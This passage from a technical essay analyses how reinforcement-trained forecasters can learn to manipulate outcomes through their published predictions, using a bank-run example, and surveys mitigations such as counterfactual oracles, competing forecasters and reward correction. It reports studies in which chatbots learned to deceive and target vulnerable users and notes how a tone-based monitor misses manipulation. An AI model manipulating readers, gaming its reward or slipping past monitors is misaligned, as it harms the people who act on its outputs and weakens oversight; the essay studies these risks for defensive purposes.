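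The division also changes the units of the KL coefficient. For a group with standard deviation σ, dividing the reward by σ has the same effect as multiplying β by σ. A coefficient of 0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.05 is equivalent to 0.00025 on the original Brier scale. Because the standard deviation differs between questions and changes during training, there is no longer a single penalized objective whose optimum a developer could calculate.

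With realized outcomes, the division can produce exaggerated forecasts even when nobody reads them. Suppose that in the earlier secret forecast for a bank with a 60% chance of a run, half the answers are "60%" and half are "90%". Without the division, "90%" scores 0.09 lower than "60%" on average. After the division, the two scores always differ by 2, whichever is higher. Since "90%" scores higher whenever the run happens, which is 60% of the time, it now scores 0.4 higher on average.

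*Uncalibrated Reasoning* demonstrates the effect with 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a positive answer. Training with standard GRPO pushed the forecasts to the lowest available number, 1%, in categories below 50% and to the highest, 99%, in categories above it. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the forecasts were well calibrated. The same pattern appeared when a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, with an average calibration error of 29 points with the division and about 4 points without it. PPO and RLOO, which do not use this division, also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

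In their 2025 forecasting experiment, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of predictions from a model trained with standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, with many at exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division reduced the share to 7.9%. But models trained with the division can still become better calibrated, as FutureWorld's did over eight days.

A developer could easily mistake this overconfidence for the shading described earlier, which also tends to push forecasts away from 50%. Retraining without the division helps separate the two, because it should remove the exaggeration caused by the algorithm and leave the part caused by influence. The two can also reinforce each other. If a newspaper publishes a 90% forecast that is merely overconfident, the depositors can make it accurate, and later training will then reward it.

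### Do learners find influence at all?

The experiments above did not give forecasters an opportunity to benefit from influence. Two other lines of work did, one with simpler predictors and one with chatbots.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if the learner would not learn the rewarded behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive.

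In one of their tests, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number but removes the error on the second, which would otherwise equal that number's variance. It can therefore reduce the total expected error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

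Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by continuing to predict zero. Each update compares a prediction with its own target and ignores how the prediction changes the next target. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Models that make the false prediction have lower errors at the next step, so this procedure keeps and copies them. Many runs then failed the test, although the loss function was unchanged.

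In a simulated news recommender, population-based training also made users' interests change earlier, faster and further. A newspaper could accidentally create the same kind of selection if it ran a separate forecaster in each of ten towns and copied the one with the best score to the others. It might then select the forecaster that made its own town most predictable, even if each forecaster had trained only on old questions, whose outcomes it could not influence.

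Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the models between copies of the environment, so that one model's influence would benefit another. This worked in their simple tests but not in the news recommender. In another test, they set a learner to value only its immediate reward, which should have removed any reason to invest in the future. Some algorithms still learned to cooperate with their own future selves. Arun proposes chaining forecasts from a model that pursues only rewards it will receive soon, but these results show that developers can't assume training will produce such a model.

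*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) shows that language models can learn to influence users when doing so makes reward easier to obtain. Chatbots were trained with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful behaviour. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target those users while behaving appropriately with the rest.

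An average over all users would have hidden most of the harm, as with the newspaper whose manipulation mainly concerned troubled banks. The result is weaker evidence about how models find vulnerable people in practice, because the main experiments told the model which users were gullible and used simulated feedback, as Carroll acknowledges in forum replies (posting as micahcarroll). He adds that in preliminary follow-up experiments, models identified exploitable users without being told and learned harmful behaviour slightly faster.

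Carroll also answers the objection that reinforcement learning may never reach its optimum. He accepts that it often gets stuck, but argues that it would be absurd to ignore what training would produce if it succeeded. The timing calculations above suggest that both sides are partly right, because the optimum shows which way training pushes, but the base rate and the supply of informative rewards determine how far the model gets in a given run.

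Carroll's comparison with an earlier Anthropic study fits this view. That study found reward tampering in only 7 of 36,000 cases, even after training intended to encourage it. He guesses that exploration was harder in that study because his chatbots received more frequent signs of improvement. A chatbot gets feedback on each conversation, and a slightly more manipulative reply can earn slightly more approval. The bank forecaster gets one noisy score per bank, and "90%" may be far from its usual forecasts. If intermediate forecasts such as 65% and 70% also score better, as they do for this bank, training can reach 90% more easily.

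None of these experiments varied the KL coefficient while training a forecaster whose published numbers changed the outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained another forecaster on resolved events and note that they did not evaluate feedback loops after deployment. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists feedback between deployed forecasts and their outcomes as a subject for future research.

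A developer could run a first experiment with simulated depositors, using the bank's response formula. The developer would publish one forecast per simulated bank and train the same base model at coefficients of 0.05 and 0.02. If the model chose only between "60%" and "90%", and the base model gave the alarming forecast one time in a thousand, the tilted optimum would have manipulation in 2.0% of forecasts at 0.05 and 64% at 0.02. If manipulation stayed near 0.1% at both coefficients, the developer could repeat the training with a base model that gives the alarming forecast one time in ten. A rise in manipulation only in the second experiment would suggest that the first model had too few examples to learn from, and that it might become manipulative with longer training.

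## Can the scoring gain be removed instead of regularized?

A KL penalty leaves the bank's gain of 0.15 in the score and penalizes the predictor for departing from its base distribution to pursue it. Several proposals instead change the training so that the gain never enters the score. If Δ is zero, exp(Δ/β) equals 1 for every β, so the tilt leaves manipulation at its base rate. A developer could then lower β to 0.005, where the more skilful answer in the earlier table reaches 94%, and manipulation would stay at 0.1% instead of becoming almost certain.

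### Scoring forecasts of past events

The simplest method is to train on questions whose answers already exist. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues showed the forecaster only news from before a cutoff date. A second, frozen language model read later news to determine what had happened, without seeing the forecasts. The second model's mistakes add noise to the score, but the forecaster cannot cause them.

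A forecast about a past bank can't affect whether there was a run, as in the town whose depositors ignored the newspaper. Exaggerating a 60% chance of a run to 90% therefore only lowers the score. At β = 0.02, the tilt would cut such forecasts from one in a thousand to about one in 90,000. So training on old questions can push manipulation below its base rate, provided the model treats live questions like old ones.

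Training only on old questions may not remove the gain. Suppose the base model has some chance of following either of two policies. One reports the most accurate number, and the other reports whatever number will score best. On old questions the two give identical forecasts and earn identical scores, so training leaves their relative odds unchanged at every β. Their forecasts differ only once the newspaper starts publishing them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this kind of generalization among four ways that a forecaster could come to exploit its influence without anyone training it to.

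One reply is that training on old questions never reinforces influence, so the second policy is only as common as the base model makes it. But any protection this gives may not survive later training. In Hudson's toy experiments, pretraining on historical data made no major difference to how models behaved once training rewarded influence.

Removing a forecast's influence from the score also removes any correction for that influence. Suppose concerts sell out 66% of the time when nobody publishes a forecast. A model trained on such concerts will publish 66%, which raises the chance to 69.2% under the earlier response function. A forecast that was accurate for the training concerts is therefore 3.2 points too low once it is published.

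### Holding the outcomes fixed at each update

The newspaper could fix this by retraining on newer concerts, whose audiences had read its forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss this procedure under the name repeated risk minimization. Each new forecast maximizes the score against the outcomes that the previous one produced:

pₜ₊₁ = the p that maximizes S(p, f(pₜ))

S(p, q) is the expected score of forecast p when the event has probability q. Since f(pₜ) is already settled when the model chooses p, the model can't raise its score by changing f(pₜ). Under a strictly proper score, f(pₜ) is then the forecast with the highest expected score, so the process stops only at a fixed point.

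This removes shading quickly. If the concert forecast starts at the exaggerated 76.7%, the next three versions publish 71.3%, 70.3% and 70.1%. Under suitable conditions, the procedure also works with gradient steps instead of full retraining. Oesterheld and colleagues find a similar result for prediction markets, where equilibrium prices are close to fixed points if each trader has little weight.

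When there are several fixed points, the starting point determines which one the model reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues count this as a safety advantage over a model that picks the fixed point with the best score. But in the bank example, an accidental choice can be just as bad. Because depositors amplify small shifts around 60%, each round of retraining enlarges any error. A model that starts at 62% publishes 73% after ten rounds and 89% after twenty, while one that starts at 58% drifts down toward 10%. Retraining would almost never stay at the honest forecast of 60%, even though it is a fixed point, and a model could cause a bank run without having been rewarded for it.

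The developer must also avoid selecting between versions by their live scores, because selecting that way would bring the incentive back, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

According to Oesterheld and colleagues, most earlier work on AI oracles, systems that only answer questions, tried to remove the oracles' influence altogether, for example by making them predict a world they can't affect. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a concrete version of this idea, the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, a random event decides whether anyone will read the answer. The oracle's score depends on what happens next only if nobody reads it, and otherwise the oracle gets a constant reward.

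Suppose the newspaper hides one bank forecast in 20 from depositors. The model's answer affects its score only in those hidden cases, where the chance of a run is 60%, so answering "90%" never improves its expected score. This also addresses the main worry about training on old questions, because a model that reports whatever number will score best would answer "60%" about a live bank too.

Because this method scores only one forecast in 20, the average differences in score are a twentieth of their usual size, and β must shrink by the same factor to get the same improvement in skill. The developer could instead train only on the hidden forecasts, but would then need 20 times as many banks. The hiding must also be unpredictable. If the model could tell which answers people would read, training would not make those answers more accurate, because their reward is constant.

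A harder problem is that the oracle doesn't predict what most readers want to know. In the Covid example, officials impose distancing only if they see a high forecast. A counterfactual oracle would predict many infections, the officials would act, and few infections would follow. The forecast is useful to officials who want to know what will happen if they do nothing, but it will badly mislead anyone who reads it as the chance of what will happen.

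### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's proposal lets forecasts influence the decision but removes the scoring gain from that influence. Two or more forecasters predict what would happen under each action a decision maker might take. The decision maker then chooses an action, and each forecaster receives its own proper score minus the average score of the others. If one action makes the world easier to predict, all the forecasters' scores rise equally, so the differences between them stay the same.

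In the earlier example, a city chose between two programmes, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with 25%. A single forecaster gained by giving the first only 20%, because the city then adopted the second, whose outcome was more predictable. Now suppose there are two forecasters, and the city judges each programme by the more favourable of its two forecasts. If one says 20% for the first programme and the other says 50%, the city still adopts the first and the liar loses by 0.09. If both say 20%, the city adopts the second and they tie, but either could have won by 0.09 by telling the truth about the first.

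Hudson's main theorem generalizes this. An equilibrium is a set of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing its own report alone. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action it would have chosen if it had known the truth, and all forecasters are honest about that action. Honesty about the other actions is also a best response, but it may not be the only one. Hudson also proves that if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores can give this guarantee. For this reason, Hudson thinks such incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident.

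The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and manipulation can return if they don't. Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts is also safe for two fully informed forecasters if the city's preferences satisfy a standard axiom. Suppose the city averages the forecasts, and both forecasters know that the first programme has a 50% chance, but only one knows that the second has a 25% chance. The other believes it is 45%. If both are honest, the city adopts the first programme and they tie. If the better-informed forecaster says that the first programme has a 10% chance, the averages become 30% and 35%, so the city adopts the second programme, which the liar knows more about, and the liar wins by 0.04. Judging each programme by its more favourable forecast prevents this lie, but Hudson leaves a general treatment of unequal information to future work.

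Competition also doesn't protect an ordinary published forecast. If two forecasters predict the bank run and the newspaper publishes their average, they tie when both say 60%. If one raises its forecast to 80%, the newspaper publishes 70%, and the chance of a run becomes 71.8%. The higher forecast is now closer to the truth and wins by about 0.007. To use Hudson's method, the newspaper would have to ask for the chance of a run under each thing it might print, keep the answers from depositors, and then decide what to print.

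The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, so a prediction that they won't enjoy the meal could still influence which dish they order. Adding detail multiplies the number of actions, but a search that repeatedly halves the list needs only about ten comparisons for a thousand actions. Hudson proves that this search preserves the incentives.

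Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training deliberately rewarded models for their effect on the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about whichever action the user took, but their accuracy across all the actions improved at first and then became much worse. The user's benefit stopped growing at about the same point. When the models competed for zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy improved and the user's benefit kept rising.

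A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for influence, but only when the two competing predictions differed. Hudson made them differ by randomly switching off parts of the network. When a model competed against a copy of itself, the result was much the same as removing the reward for influence, because the two methods produce nearly identical gradients. The result with differing predictions is also some evidence that moderate disagreement doesn't ruin the method, though only in a simulated world where the researcher knows every probability.

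### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) separates predicting what will happen from deciding what to publish. The predictor is trained on a fixed dataset to approximate the Bayesian posterior for that data. Before training, the developers rewrite most text as a record that someone made a claim, so an alarmist article about a bank becomes evidence of what its author wrote. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating the author.

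The design treats a published forecast as an intervention, an event that someone brings about from outside. The newspaper can ask for the chance of a run if it publishes 60%, if it publishes 90%, or if it publishes nothing. The answers to such questions describe the response function f, so the predictor can report its own influence without gaining from it. Training never rewards, ranks or selects a predictor for the consequences of its forecasts, whether real, predicted or desired. Developers may add later outcomes to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

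Separate code then looks for a fixed point. For the bank, it must choose between 10%, 60% and 90% by explicit rules. If the rule were to pick the forecast with the lowest risk of a run, the newspaper would publish 10%. This still uses a forecast to influence depositors, but people chose the direction and can inspect the rule. This approach also depends heavily on the predictor's estimate of f. If depositors ignored the newspaper, the chance of a run would stay at 60% and the published 10% would be false reassurance.

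A guardrail also compares the risk of harm if the newspaper publishes the forecast with the risk if it doesn't. Publishing a forecast of 90% would raise the log odds of a run by about 1.8. If that increase exceeds the developers' limit, the system withholds the forecast.

Bengio and colleagues also ask whether training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log odds of a chosen harm by more than a set threshold, compared with never publishing anything. They group predictors into bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialization, before training has begun. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. Adding up over the bands gives

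P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The exponential tilt satisfies a similar inequality when Δ is not negative:

P(manipulative forecast) ≤ ε × exp(Δ/β)

Both multiply a prior share by an enrichment factor. This comparison is ours, and the quantities differ in important ways.

| | Exponential tilt | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prior share | ε, the share of one base model's answers | R_shell, the share of possible predictors at a given loss |
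| Enrichment factor | exp(Δ/β) | C_bad |
| Source of enrichment | The reward for influence | Accidental links between danger and what training responds to |

C_bad contains no reward for influence, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to be small, but they have no formula for its value. If C_bad were 1,000 and R_shell were one in a billion, at most one training run in a million would produce a dangerous predictor.

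They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm requires it to miss danger in 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

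The bank is a much less favourable case because a single forecast can cause the run. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that one mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. Errors in a neural network may also be far from independent, since one learned tendency can affect thousands of answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the ways predictors most often vary also tend to produce harmful errors.

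Much of the safety case depends on assumptions. The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists, and the paper doesn't establish that either factor is small for any specific harm. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it. Even a perfect posterior might miss a hazard that barely appears in the data, and many individually acceptable forecasts could add up to an unacceptable risk. The paper gives only a list of requirements for the text-rewriting method and reports no trained predictor. Its safety argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or how several predictors might interact.

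### Correcting the reward

A developer who keeps ordinary outcome-scored training could subtract the gain directly. Shapira and colleagues derive such a correction for sycophancy. Among all models that are no more sycophantic than the base model, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the fully trained model. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every sycophantic answer produces exactly this model. In the notation used here, the smallest sufficient penalty is

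β·ln(m₁/m₀)

which is the effective gain defined earlier, or 0.15 in the bank's two-answer case.

The penalty works only if the developer can identify which forecasts to penalize. Suppose a monitor identifies manipulative forecasts by their alarming tone, in the earlier case where one alarming text in ten convinces depositors. At β = 0.02, a penalty of 0.104 keeps alarming texts at 0.1% of all forecasts. But nearly all of them are now convincing, so the monitor would report no change even though forecasts that actually manipulate have become ten times more common.

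A penalty on every forecast of 90% would have the opposite fault, because some banks have a 90% chance of failing whatever the newspaper prints. At β = 0.02, a 0.15 penalty on an honest warning about such a bank would divide the predictor's odds of issuing it by about 1,800. To avoid both errors, the developer needs to know how depositors would have behaved without the forecast, and the need for that same information made Chan's audits difficult.

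Human experts could supply some of this information, but they would rarely see a manipulative forecast in a random sample. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore use envelope sampling to choose which outputs experts label before training begins. For each output, they find the highest probability it could have after training on any reward close to the current judge's. They then sample outputs in proportion to these probabilities. In their model of rare bad outputs with total base probability ε, ordinary sampling needs roughly 1/ε times as many labels as envelope sampling.

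The sycophancy experiment agreed closely with this prediction. Collecting labels for all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 with ordinary sampling from the base model. After 256 labels, the error rate at a KL coefficient of 0.25 was 2.1% with envelope sampling and still above 33% with ordinary sampling.

In another experiment, a language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, even if they included invented vital signs. The researchers used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions. When those eight came from the base model, 19.8% of the notes written after training contained at least three invented vital signs, compared with 1.0% when the eight came from envelope sampling. The labels came from another language model instead of physicians, who would normally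 provide them. The theory also assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which developers usually can't verify.

For the bank, an expert would have to read about 1,000 of the base model's forecasts to find one manipulative example. At β = 0.02, the tilted model produces one in fewer than two draws on average, so sampling from a model already optimized for the score would save a lot of work. The method is less useful for slight shading, because an expert who reads a concert forecast of 74% has nothing to mark as wrong. In such cases, correcting the score would require labels from experiments on how readers respond.
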